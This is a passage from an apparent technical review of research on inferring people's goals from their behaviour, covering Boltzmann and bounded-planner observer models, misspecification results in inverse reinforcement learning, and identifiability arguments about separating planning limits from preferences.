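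Gates and colleagues explain these inferences with the drift diffusion model, a standard model of how people make quick decisions. The decision-maker gathers noisy evidence about which option is better and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. If one option is much better, the evidence reaches the threshold sooner. A more careful person has a higher threshold, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes.

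With two options and no initial bias, the drift diffusion model's choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and a higher threshold has the same effect on them as a higher β. The model also predicts how long the choice takes. So if people draw conclusions from hesitation, that doesn't by itself show that they expect others to search ahead with a limited budget.

Gates and colleagues also found that observers considered whether the person in the video was feeling careful or careless. But 212 of the 481 participants in the main experiment testing this failed the planned attention check. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis, and report similar results when they excluded those who failed.

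The averages in the first experiment don't show that about one participant in ten ignored the time completely and gave the strongest possible preference after every choice. In the second experiment, the model predicted equally confident answers whether the person had chosen both of the items being compared or neither, but observers were more confident when the person had chosen both.

Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues studied pauses that do involve planning in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*. They used Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free a red one. Participants watched videos in which a character called Alex paused in front of a puzzle, said they'd "got it", and produced the shortest solution. In one experiment, 120 people judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming, and in another, 120 judged how much of the solution Alex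 had remembered from solving the puzzle before.

To estimate how much thinking a puzzle needs, the researchers wrote a solver that works backwards from the exit. It finds the cars that block the red one, then the cars that block those, and prefers to clear whichever obstacle looks easiest. If Alex pauses for much longer than this should take, the model infers daydreaming. If the pause is too short, it infers memory. Berke and colleagues compared this model with one that searches without judging which moves look promising, and with one that only counts the moves in the solution:

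| Model | Correlation, daydreaming | Correlation, remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by estimated effort | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Search without guidance | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Number of moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

These results are stronger because the researchers preregistered the first two models' settings and predictions, and because the third model did worst even though they fitted it directly to people's answers. However, they showed participants two warm-up videos in which Alex paused for exactly as long as the main model predicted. The videos were meant to teach participants how fast Alex thinks, but they probably also helped that model match participants' answers.

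In the word-guessing study, by contrast, unguided search matched people slightly better, perhaps because there were so many goals to consider. In Rush Hour, observers could concentrate on one puzzle with a known goal, and many reported trying to solve it themselves, so they may have simulated Alex's planning in more detail.

Such a simulation could just reflect the observer's own speed, but in a 2024 follow-up, Berke and three colleagues found no sign of this bias.

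In Rush Hour, the observers already knew what Alex wanted. Zhang and colleagues used Sokoban to test whether a pause also helps people infer a goal. On some maps, one goal was easy and the other was hard or impossible. When participants played these maps themselves, they thought for an average of 2.8 seconds before the key move with the easy goal and 7.8 seconds with the hard one. A long pause should have been good evidence for the hard goal.

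Observers used this evidence only a little. They gave the easy goal a probability of 86% after a short pause and 75% after a long one, so the longer pause roughly halved its odds. On the maps with informative moves, changing the direction of a single move changed the odds by a factor of about 13. On a third set of maps, where one goal offered two good paths, pause length barely affected observers' judgments. This was reasonable, because the players' thinking times for the two goals differed by less than a second.

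Adding timing to the planning program didn't improve its overall match with people, though it helped on the maps with an easy goal. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, had found that timing could help substantially when the observer had seen relatively few actions. In the maze, an observer might learn something from seeing the agent hesitate at the red gem's first door, but would learn much more from seeing it use its only key.

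## What happens when the observer assumes the wrong model

People watching an agent can all agree about its goal and still be wrong. Most researchers use simulations to measure how much a mistaken model of the agent's errors harms inference. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that nobody can assign a bias to a volunteer, or check an inference about what a real person wants without already knowing what that person wants.

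### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(state) = the maximum, over the available actions, of the average of [reward + γ × V(next state)]

The average is over the possible results of an action, and γ is the discount factor. In the three-by-three grid, with no discounting, the square directly below the café is worth 9 to a shopper who wants coffee (10 for going in, minus 1 for the step). The square below that is worth 8, and the shopper's starting square is worth 7. Each round of value iteration applies the equation once and accounts for one more step, so a shopper who planned with only two rounds wouldn't know about a café three steps away.

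Each change to the equation gives a different kind of person:

| Change to the equation | Simulated person |
|---|---|
| Replace the maximum with an average that favours better actions | Chooses with Boltzmann noise |
| Exaggerate or flatten the differences between likely and unlikely results | Misjudges how much control they have |
| Make good results, or bad ones, seem more likely | Is an optimist or a pessimist |
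| Shrink large rewards and weigh losses differently from gains | Is more or less afraid of losses |
| Count the best moment instead of the total | Cares about peaks |
| Lower γ | Is impatient |
| Apply the equation only a few times | Ignores everything beyond a fixed horizon |
| Discount hyperbolically | Changes their mind as a reward gets closer |

None of these people searches with a heuristic or commits to a partial plan. The one with the fixed horizon is closest to the bounded planner.

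The first tests used 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had a reward of unknown size, with four possible sizes each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. That is few enough for the observer to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so any failure comes from its model of the person and not from approximation in the calculation.

Chan and colleagues scored the observer by its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward. An observer that is certain of the true reward scores 0. An observer that learns nothing, and so still assigns equal probability to all 64 candidates, scores 4.16.

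### Mistaking a bias for noise

The observer's inferences became much worse when it assumed Boltzmann noise with a β of 10 regardless of the person's real bias. This decline was far larger than the differences between biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

Their gridworld example has a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearby reward and walks to it. The Boltzmann observer assumes that the person knew about both, and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

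An observer that does worse than the prior can still guess the right goal most of the time, because log loss also penalises overconfidence. Suppose there are two possible goals and an observer is always 99% sure of one of them. If it is right four times out of five, its average log loss is 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50–50, but its best guess is still better than chance. Log loss matters more for an assistant that acts on its inferences, because overconfidence stops it from checking them.

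An observer with the wrong model can also mistake an error for a preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers with limited attention on a road with patches of ice. The observer assumes the drivers have unlimited attention, so it can explain a driver crossing the ice only by noise, discounting or a reward for driving on ice.

The observer doesn't need a perfect model to avoid these errors. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer that knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. They also tested an observer that assumed a low γ when the person had a fixed horizon, or the reverse. It beat the Boltzmann observer in both cases. This is encouraging for modelling limited planning without knowing exactly how people plan, but the two kinds of short-sightedness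 are similar, since both make people favour what is near.

### What a short-sighted driver gives away

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's behaviour can be more informative about their goals than a perfectly rational person's, provided that the observer knows about the bias. In their random problems, this was true at some strength of every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses. They compared the rational person with the most informative strength of each bias, so this doesn't mean that biases usually help the observer.

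The clearest example is a simulated driver who wants to merge between two slower cars in the next lane without losing speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The observer knows how many steps ahead the driver plans and has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. An observer that learned nothing would have a log loss of 1.386.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight |
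|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver with the longest horizon merged in much the same way however much weight it put on speed, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about that weight. With a shorter horizon, drivers who put enough weight on speed overtook by going off the road, while the others merged.

The log losses are almost exactly what one would expect if the observer could see only which manoeuvre the planner chose. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, the observer can narrow the possibilities to two, which gives a log loss of 0.693. If only one weight leads to a different manoeuvre, the average log loss is 0.824. So the striking result rests on a single difference in behaviour among four weights in one traffic situation. The planner was also deterministic, so Chan and colleagues had to invent a noise model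 to use Bayes' rule.

Another version of the test used a method that returns a single best estimate of the reward. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true weights, its estimates scored 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 at the three horizons. But the method's search started at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, so the first two scores are higher than they would be in practice.

The principle behind the result is more certain than the numbers. Behaviour reveals a goal only if different goals would lead to different behaviour. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always picks the second, so the observer never learns how much it is worth. A Boltzmann chooser with a β of 1 picks it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on its value, so an observer who sees enough choices can work out the value. Chan and colleagues prove that in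 some cases a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, while a noisy person's reveals it completely.

Some researchers have even suggested training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. That would work only if the robot had an accurate model of the short-sightedness, and the researchers' own tests show what happens when it doesn't.

### Fitting β to the person

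The Boltzmann observer in these tests had a fixed β, which may have made it look worse than necessary. In the shopper example, raising β from 1 to 10 would cut the probability of the café after one rightward step from 12% to about 1 in 500 million. The tests used a different reward scale, but on any scale, an observer with too high a β treats ordinary mistakes as near-proof of the wrong goal.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much an observer gains by estimating β first. They gave a simulated person four known rewards to pursue, collected five responses for each, and chose the β that made those responses most probable. The observer then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more responses. They scored the inferred reward by its *regret*, the amount of reward a program would lose by acting on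 it instead of the true reward.

When the simulated people were Boltzmann choosers, the fitted observer did about as well as one that was told the true β. When the people were very noisy, it did much better than an observer with a default β of 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. Assuming too low a β for a person who makes no mistakes still leaves the true reward among the best explanations, but the observer is less confident in it.

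Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with three of the biases from the earlier study, who chose with Boltzmann noise at a β of 1 based on their distorted values. The default observer therefore assumed the right amount of noise and ignored only the bias. Fitting β still improved on the default for people who were short-sighted (low γ) and for people who cared about peaks, so changing β can partly make up for a bias that isn't noise. It didn't help with optimists and pessimists. An observer given the true bias often did far better than both the default observer and the one with a fitted β.

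Fitting β on one reward and using it on another makes sense only if the right β is the same for both. The right β was nearly the same across rewards for short-sighted people, but it varied a lot for optimists. When the optimism or pessimism was extreme, no Boltzmann agent with any of the rewards tested behaved much like the person.

Extreme short-sightedness caused a different failure. With a γ of 0.1, a reward three steps further away counts for a thousandth as much. The fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, but the observer still did worse than one that knew about the bias. The model matched about equally well whichever reward the observer assumed, so it could predict the agent's actions but not recover its goal.

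In a small study, seven people moved through a gridworld with deliberately slippery controls. Each person demonstrated five assigned rewards and compared pairs of routes for each. The observer fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Fitting β improved its inferences from the demonstrations, which were hard to give, but made little difference for the comparisons, which people already got nearly right.

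### How much a small error matters

Every model of people is wrong to some degree, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it can. Given any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any problem with continuous actions (such as steering angles), the paper shows how to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is very far from the one the observer infers.

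In a simple example of the construction, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Most people who like low numbers pick low ones, as the observer expects. But suppose that people with the strongest liking for low numbers also have a fixation on a tiny interval around 1. When someone picks 1, the observer, unaware of the fixation, infers a strong liking for high numbers. The interval is so small that the fixation hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, so the observer's model counts as nearly right.

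Hong and colleagues think that this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the person's quirks have to fall on exactly the actions in the demonstrations. Their second result rules such quirks out and gives a guarantee:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If the observer plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the unknown reward, the curve must have a single hump and bend by at least c everywhere. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as the reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further.

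Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this assumption. In a three-by-three grid, going up can be the best move when the reward is below 4 or above 6 and a bad one in between. They don't establish how common such cases are. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the model error for people who are more short-sighted than the observer assumes. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed γ of 0.98 and a true one of 0.9, this limit is 1,200. By comparison, an observer that gave a 1% chance to something the person always did would have an error of only 4.6.

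Their experiments are therefore more informative than the formula. In three gridworlds, they simulated people who underestimated the risk of being knocked off course or discounted the future too heavily. In the computer game Lunar Lander, they simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was. In all of these experiments, small errors in the observer's model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward.

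They also collected flights from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. The people tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach an off-centre pad. The researchers then gave the observer a series of pilot models, starting with a near-perfect one and mixing in more and more of the imitation network. The observer's estimate of the pad's position improved as the network's share grew.

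This result is encouraging, but the test was an easy one. The network served as both the "person" and the end point of the series, so the observer's model moved in a straight line towards the correct one. Real improvements to a model may fix one error but leave another, or add a new one. The network also pooled ten people, so it didn't represent any one of them.

The results don't contradict those of Chan and colleagues, which often involved large biases. The two groups also measured different things. Hong and colleagues scored the distance between the observer's best estimate and the truth, which doesn't penalise overconfidence.

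### What the Boltzmann model tolerates in theory

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate even with unlimited data. Their stricter standard of success requires the inferred reward to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward, while their looser one requires only that the two rewards agree on which policies are best.

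The Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β under the stricter standard, but under the looser one it tolerates any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error under either standard.

An agent that plans perfectly but slips 5% of the time meets the looser condition because it still takes the best action most often, so a Boltzmann observer would eventually work out what is best for it. A bounded planner may not meet the condition. In the corridor with the key to the left and a locked door thirty steps to the right, an agent with an average search budget of 18 states would set off the wrong way about 84% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues found that this budget best matched human judgements. A Boltzmann observer that was free to infer any reward would conclude that going right was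 best, and would become more confident of this the more it saw.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman and colleagues showing that an observer can go catastrophically wrong if it is mistaken about which options a person is choosing among. A planner whose search never reached the key is choosing among fewer options than the Boltzmann observer assumes.

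The tolerance for a wrong β seems to conflict with what Ghosal and colleagues found. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why β can be harmless: an observer that assumes the wrong β infers a rescaled reward, which represents the same preferences. This works only if the observer is free to rescale the reward. In goal inference it usually isn't, because each candidate goal has a fixed reward. A wrong β then makes the observer too confident or not confident enough, especially after only a few actions.

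A wrong discount factor (γ) is more troublesome. Skalse and Abate (2024) show why in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using an example in which an agent can go from A to C directly or through B. One possible reward is zero everywhere, and another gives a bonus of 90 for reaching B and a penalty of 100 on the next step. If γ is 0.9, the penalty is worth −90 when discounted by one step and cancels the bonus, so the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. If γ is 0.95, the penalty is worth −95, so going through B gives a net loss of 5 and the agent avoids it. An observer that assumes 0.9 when the truth is 0.95 therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, even though the agent values the route through B differently under each. Multiplying the bonus and penalty by a thousand makes the loss a thousand times larger, so even a tiny error in γ can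 have serious effects.

These effects are measured by the distance between the inferred and true rewards, which runs from 0, where the two rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the observer has even a slightly wrong value for the discount factor γ, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true if it is slightly wrong about what actions do. And if the agent's behaviour differs even slightly from what the Boltzmann model predicts, the inferred reward could be almost the opposite of the true one. A person who barely prefers coffee to tea acts almost exactly like one who barely prefers tea, so a small error in the model can lead the observer to infer the wrong preference.

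These are worst cases, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. A single pair of badly behaved rewards breaks the guarantee, even if the observer would do well with nearly all the others. Goal inference also rules out many of the bad pairs. In the 2022 paper, they note that a wrong γ may do no harm if the observer knows that only one transition earns a reward, because γ then has no effect on which policy is best. An agent in the maze that wants a single gem is close to this case. An observer that has to infer a whole set of likes and dislikes is at much greater risk of being misled by a wrong model.

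Skalse and Abate also criticise the more optimistic result of Hong and colleagues for measuring the error in the inferred reward as a squared distance. Two rewards can be numerically close and still recommend opposite behaviour, or be far apart and recommend the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues had listed their choice of distance among the things to improve.

### The opposite mistake

Most of this work tests a Boltzmann observer on an agent that isn't Boltzmann-noisy. An observer that expects bounded planning can also be wrong. Suppose the agent in the maze with one key and two doors is only Boltzmann-noisy, with β = 1, and opens door A. The observer that expects half of all searches to miss door B becomes 95% sure that the agent wants red, but this agent would open door A only if it wanted yellow.

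This table gives the average log loss after one action, with the two gems equally likely to be the goal:

| What the observer assumes | Agent is a bounded planner | Agent is Boltzmann-noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded planner, 5% slips | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Bounded planner, 20% slips | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Boltzmann, step costs | Infinite | 0.43 |
| Boltzmann, discounted reward | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Nothing (stays at 50–50) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

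Here the bounded planner slips 5% of the time, and the noisy agent incurs a penalty for each step. Either kind of observer can do worse than the prior if it assumes the wrong kind of agent. The second row suggests that assuming more slips than there really are is a useful precaution for the bounded-planner observer. It worsens the observer's inferences very little when its model is right and improves them considerably when its model is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry for β.

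There are fewer tests of observers that wrongly assume a bounded planner than of observers that wrongly assume Boltzmann noise. SIPS lost some accuracy on Boltzmann agents, even though their high β made them an easy case, and a wrong guess about the planner's heuristic could do more harm. Chan and colleagues' study found a more hopeful result when the observer assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, but that observer was wrong about one number in an equation. An observer that assumes the wrong heuristic is wrong about what the agent overlooks.

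### From simulated people to real ones

A simulation can prove that an error is possible and show how it arises, but it can't show how often real people cause it, because the researchers choose which biases to include and how strong to make them. The simulated people in these studies mostly have one bias each, and the best-performing observers assume exactly that bias. Real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described.

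People also change with experience. Someone who has once found a door locked will probably look for the key first next time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error, including those of Evans and colleagues and of Laidlaw and Dragan, assume that a person's policy stays the same over time.

Assigning real people a goal avoids part of the problem, because the researchers then know which goal the observer should infer. Ghosal and colleagues did this in a slippery gridworld, and Hong and colleagues did it in a lunar lander game. But much of the difficulty in both tasks came from the controls. People who know where to go but can't steer are making errors of action, so these studies provide little evidence about whether an observer should allow for limited search.

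Changing how a model assumes people plan doesn't necessarily change the reward it infers. In the road-crossing and highway games, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* predicted people's actions better by letting their foresight vary, but the reward it learned was consistent with the standard model's. That could mean the standard model had already inferred what the players wanted, or that both models were wrong in the same way. The data can't show which, because the players' own rewards are unknown.

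A more direct test would assign each person a gem to reach in a maze where wasting a key can put it out of reach, keep the failed attempts, and compare how well a Boltzmann observer and a bounded-planner observer infer the assigned gem from the same routes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues collected human routes that nearly meet these requirements, but the routes may not include any failed attempts.

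## Telling a planning limit from a preference

Suppose a maze holds a yellow gem in the open and a red gem behind a locked door, and the only key is a long way off. On a hundred visits, an agent takes the yellow gem every time and never goes near the key. It may prefer yellow, or it may prefer red but always stop planning before it works out that it could fetch the key. Both explanations predict this behaviour on every visit, so watching more visits to the same maze would not distinguish them.

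Most of the observers described so far avoid this difficulty because their designers chose a search budget, a β or a list of goals in advance. Inferring planning limits and preferences together raises the question of *identifiability*, which is whether any amount of behaviour could single out the right combination.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two things. The reward R is what the agent wants. The planner p is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and limits. Together they produce the policy π:

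p(R) = π

They make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that it already knows the whole policy. It can predict what the agent will do in any state, so it has nothing more to learn from watching. It still has to work out which planner and which reward produced the policy, and many pairs fit equally well. These are some of them for the agent in the maze:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
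| Stops searching before it finds the key | Red is best |
| Plans perfectly | Yellow is best |
| Does as badly as it can | Yellow is worst |
| Takes the yellow gem whatever the reward is | Anything at all |

The last row shows that any reward fits the behaviour if the planner ignores it. The third row reverses the sign of the reward in the second row, and its planner reverses the sign again before planning, so the behaviour stays the same. Every pair of planner and reward has a counterpart like this.

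An assistant should point out the key if the first row is true, hand over the yellow gem if the second is, and hide the yellow gem if the third is. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward it can't rule out under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't help:

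1. Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy with one short instruction, which is to run the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A few extra lines turn the policy into a pair that nobody would accept. One such pair is the planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a planner that looks one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, which makes the agent perfectly rational.
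3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
4. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program, so the intended pair is about as short as its mirror image.

This proves only that simplicity can't reject the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair takes longer to describe, in which case simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They argue that the intended pair must specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and change their minds about it, so these judgements must contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

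The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for a simple maze agent. A bounded planner needs only a search method, a few numbers and a gem as its goal, and this may well be the shortest program that produces its policy. The absurd pairs could then contain that program as a component and be only slightly longer, so simplicity would still not clearly separate them from the bounded planner.

The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Simplicity still fails if it counts running time as well as length, because a planner that ignores its reward can run as fast as the policy itself.

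They suggest that looking inside the agent might help. In their example, a poker player with a very strong hand calls against an opponent who has been betting confidently. The player may want the money and have worked out from the cards that the opponent's hand is probably weaker. Or the player may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and have judged from the confident betting that the opponent will win. These opposite rewards lead to the same call, but the first calculation uses the cards and the second uses the opponent's betting. An observer who could read the player's program might be able to tell which reward the player has, if the program's variables meant what their names suggest. Reading a human brain this way would be much harder.

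People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They conclude that people can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. A program that infers goals from behaviour would need such assumptions too.

### Why better predictions don't settle it

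Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

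Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. But even a perfect model of a person would only let a machine copy that person, mistakes included. To do better, the machine needs information about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and accurate predictions don't provide it. Christiano therefore calls the error model, which describes those mistakes, "the main affair", and doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

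In the maze with the far key, a Boltzmann observer would conclude from a hundred visits that the agent prefers yellow, while a bounded-planner observer might not, because the two assume different error models.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is good enough. Driving from one place to another is one of his examples, but designing a city falls outside the exception. Mazes and block puzzles are narrow in the same way as driving, so inferring goals correctly in them doesn't rebut his argument.

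### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead of choosing an error model by hand. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so the observer can't invent a new planner for each maze. This isn't enough, because a planner that perfectly maximises reward and one that perfectly minimises it both behave consistently across tasks. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

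Their planner was a neural network with a structure based on value iteration. It took a map and a reward and produced a policy. In the version with known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks until its policies matched the agents' behaviour. They then fixed the network and, for each of 1,000 new tasks, adjusted the reward until the network's policy matched what the agent did.

The other version had no known rewards. The researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agents' behaviour.

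They tested both versions on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, one was short-sighted, two were tempted by nearby rewards in the same way as Alice and Beth, and two misjudged how reliably their moves would work. There was also a version of each with Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages calculated from the paper's results:

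| Observer's planner | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, assumes optimal agents | 96% | 48% |
| Network trained on optimal agents | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network instead of an exact planner reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. For optimal agents, the exact planner scored 98%, and the two learned planners scored 87% and 88%. The network ran only ten rounds of value iteration, so it may itself have planned too few steps ahead for some of the maps.

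Their conclusion fits the results for agents without noise, where learning the planner was no better than training the network on optimal agents. For noisy agents, the learned planners did far better than the exact one, but the paper doesn't report results for an exact planner tuned to noisy agents, which would have been a fairer comparison. Learning helped most clearly with agents that were both noisy and tempted. With known rewards, the network scored nearly 99% on these agents, compared with about 76% when it assumed Boltzmann noise.

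The short-sighted agent is the closest of the six to a bounded planner. Without noise, the learned planners scored 81% and 83% on it, and the network trained on optimal agents scored 83%. The method's assumptions favour neither model family, and it can in principle learn limited foresight, but here it did no better than the network trained on optimal agents.

Another of their results shows the planner-reward ambiguity in practice. When the researchers left out the initial training on a perfect planner, the network's accuracy at predicting optimal agents' moves on new maps rose from 64% to 72%. But acting on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The inferred planner and reward together explained the behaviour, but the reward was almost useless to any other planner.

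### Changing the difficulty but not the preferences

A more promising way to separate a limit from a preference is to make the problem easier without changing what the agent could gain. In the maze with the far key, the observer could wall off the side passages, leaving the gems and route lengths unchanged. A limited search would then be more likely to find the key.

Suppose an agent that prefers red and an agent that prefers yellow both take the yellow gem on 95% of visits to the original maze. Even a hundred visits would not change the observer's odds on which agent it is watching. In the easier maze, the agent that prefers red finds the key and takes the red gem 95% of the time, while the other still takes the yellow gem 95% of the time, so a single visit changes the odds by a factor of 19.

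The two-star mazes of Jacob and colleagues work this way, since the agent gives up on the orange star when the path to it is harder to find but not longer. They point out that no pair of rewards would make a perfect planner take all the routes in their example. They also suggest helping such an agent with a hint about which way to turn first. The hint would also help tell a planning limit from a preference, because an agent that preferred the blue star would have no reason to follow it.

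This method favours bounded-planner models, because a Boltzmann agent with fixed rewards and a fixed β chooses in the same way however hard the search is. But it works only if the observer limits what the agent can care about. Otherwise, the agent may simply dislike side passages. A person may also dislike searching, which makes the planning limit partly a preference. When Jacob and colleagues inferred search budgets in chess, they could assume that the players wanted to win.

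Dubey and colleagues developed a way to choose the environments that reveal the most about how an agent plans. The method estimates how much, on average, the agent's behaviour in each environment would reduce the observer's uncertainty. They tested it on simulated agents that look one, two or three steps ahead in a tree of hidden rewards.

In a tree two levels deep, the three planning horizons produced almost the same behaviour, so the observer could only guess and was right a third of the time. With a five-level tree, it identified every horizon correctly in one test, but the scores suggest that this test included only one set of behaviour per horizon. In a larger set of simulations, it was right 69% of the time with five levels and 72% with six.

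The best tree also depended on what the researchers wanted to infer. When they had to infer memory as well as horizon, deeper trees usually gave more information, but shallower ones often gave more per click. They also report that, with the two-level tree, the observer correctly identified every agent with the shortest horizon and smallest memory. This is probably an accident, because there were six combinations of horizon and memory and the observer was right one time in six overall, as it would be if it always gave that answer.

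Mistakes can reveal a goal, as Chan and colleagues found with the short-sighted driver, so an environment can be informative even if people do badly in it.

Dubey and colleagues model agents that combine limited foresight with Boltzmann choice, so their method doesn't favour either alone. The method also assumes the observer knows the rewards, so it measures planning limits but doesn't separate them from preferences. An observer could measure someone's planning horizon in tasks with assigned rewards, then use it to infer what the person wants elsewhere. This would work only if the horizon stayed the same across tasks, but Callaway and colleagues found that people adapt their search to the problem.

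### What the agent notices

An agent can also miss the key because it pays no attention to it, however long it searches. In the model used in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a driver decides which objects to think about before setting off:

P(set of objects) ∝ exp(how well the resulting plan would work − number of objects + bias)

The bias makes the driver more or less likely to notice certain objects, such as ice. The driver then plans perfectly on a simplified road that contains only the noticed objects, and uses it for the whole trip. Like the original bounded planner, this driver can make several bad moves because of one early omission.

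An observer that assumes full attention can explain such a driver only by noise, discounting or a reward for driving on ice. To test these explanations, the researchers simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice, on a road with two patches of ice between traffic cones. Moving on ice carried a 40% risk of slipping sideways. The observer knew the true reward for reaching the goal and the penalties for hitting things.

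Even the best combination didn't reproduce the driver's behaviour. The real driver crossed the two patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A bonus makes ice attractive, but a driver with full attention still allows for the risk of slipping. The real driver had overlooked both the ice and the risk.

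The researchers tried only bonuses for driving on ice, either anywhere or between cones, so this result doesn't rule out every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests that a reward tailored to each square and action could come much closer, though it would reveal nothing useful about what the driver wanted.

An observer that used the attention model could often recover the biases themselves. In simulations of 1,000 drivers, it estimated the biases about ice and cones well, but did worse on parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tend to notice parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has less effect on how they drive. In a more realistic simulator with traffic from real roads, the observer needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate three biases.

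All the drivers were simulated, and the observer needed to know their rewards and have a list of possible biases. The approach is closer to the bounded-planner family, but it limits attention instead of search. It uses an exponential formula like the Boltzmann one to select what the driver notices rather than how the driver moves. Inferring biases and rewards together remains future work.

### Agents that are still learning

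Someone who has just arrived in a maze may leave the key alone because they don't yet know what it opens. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from such a learner's actions without seeing the learner's rewards. The answer depends on what the observer assumes about how the learner learns.

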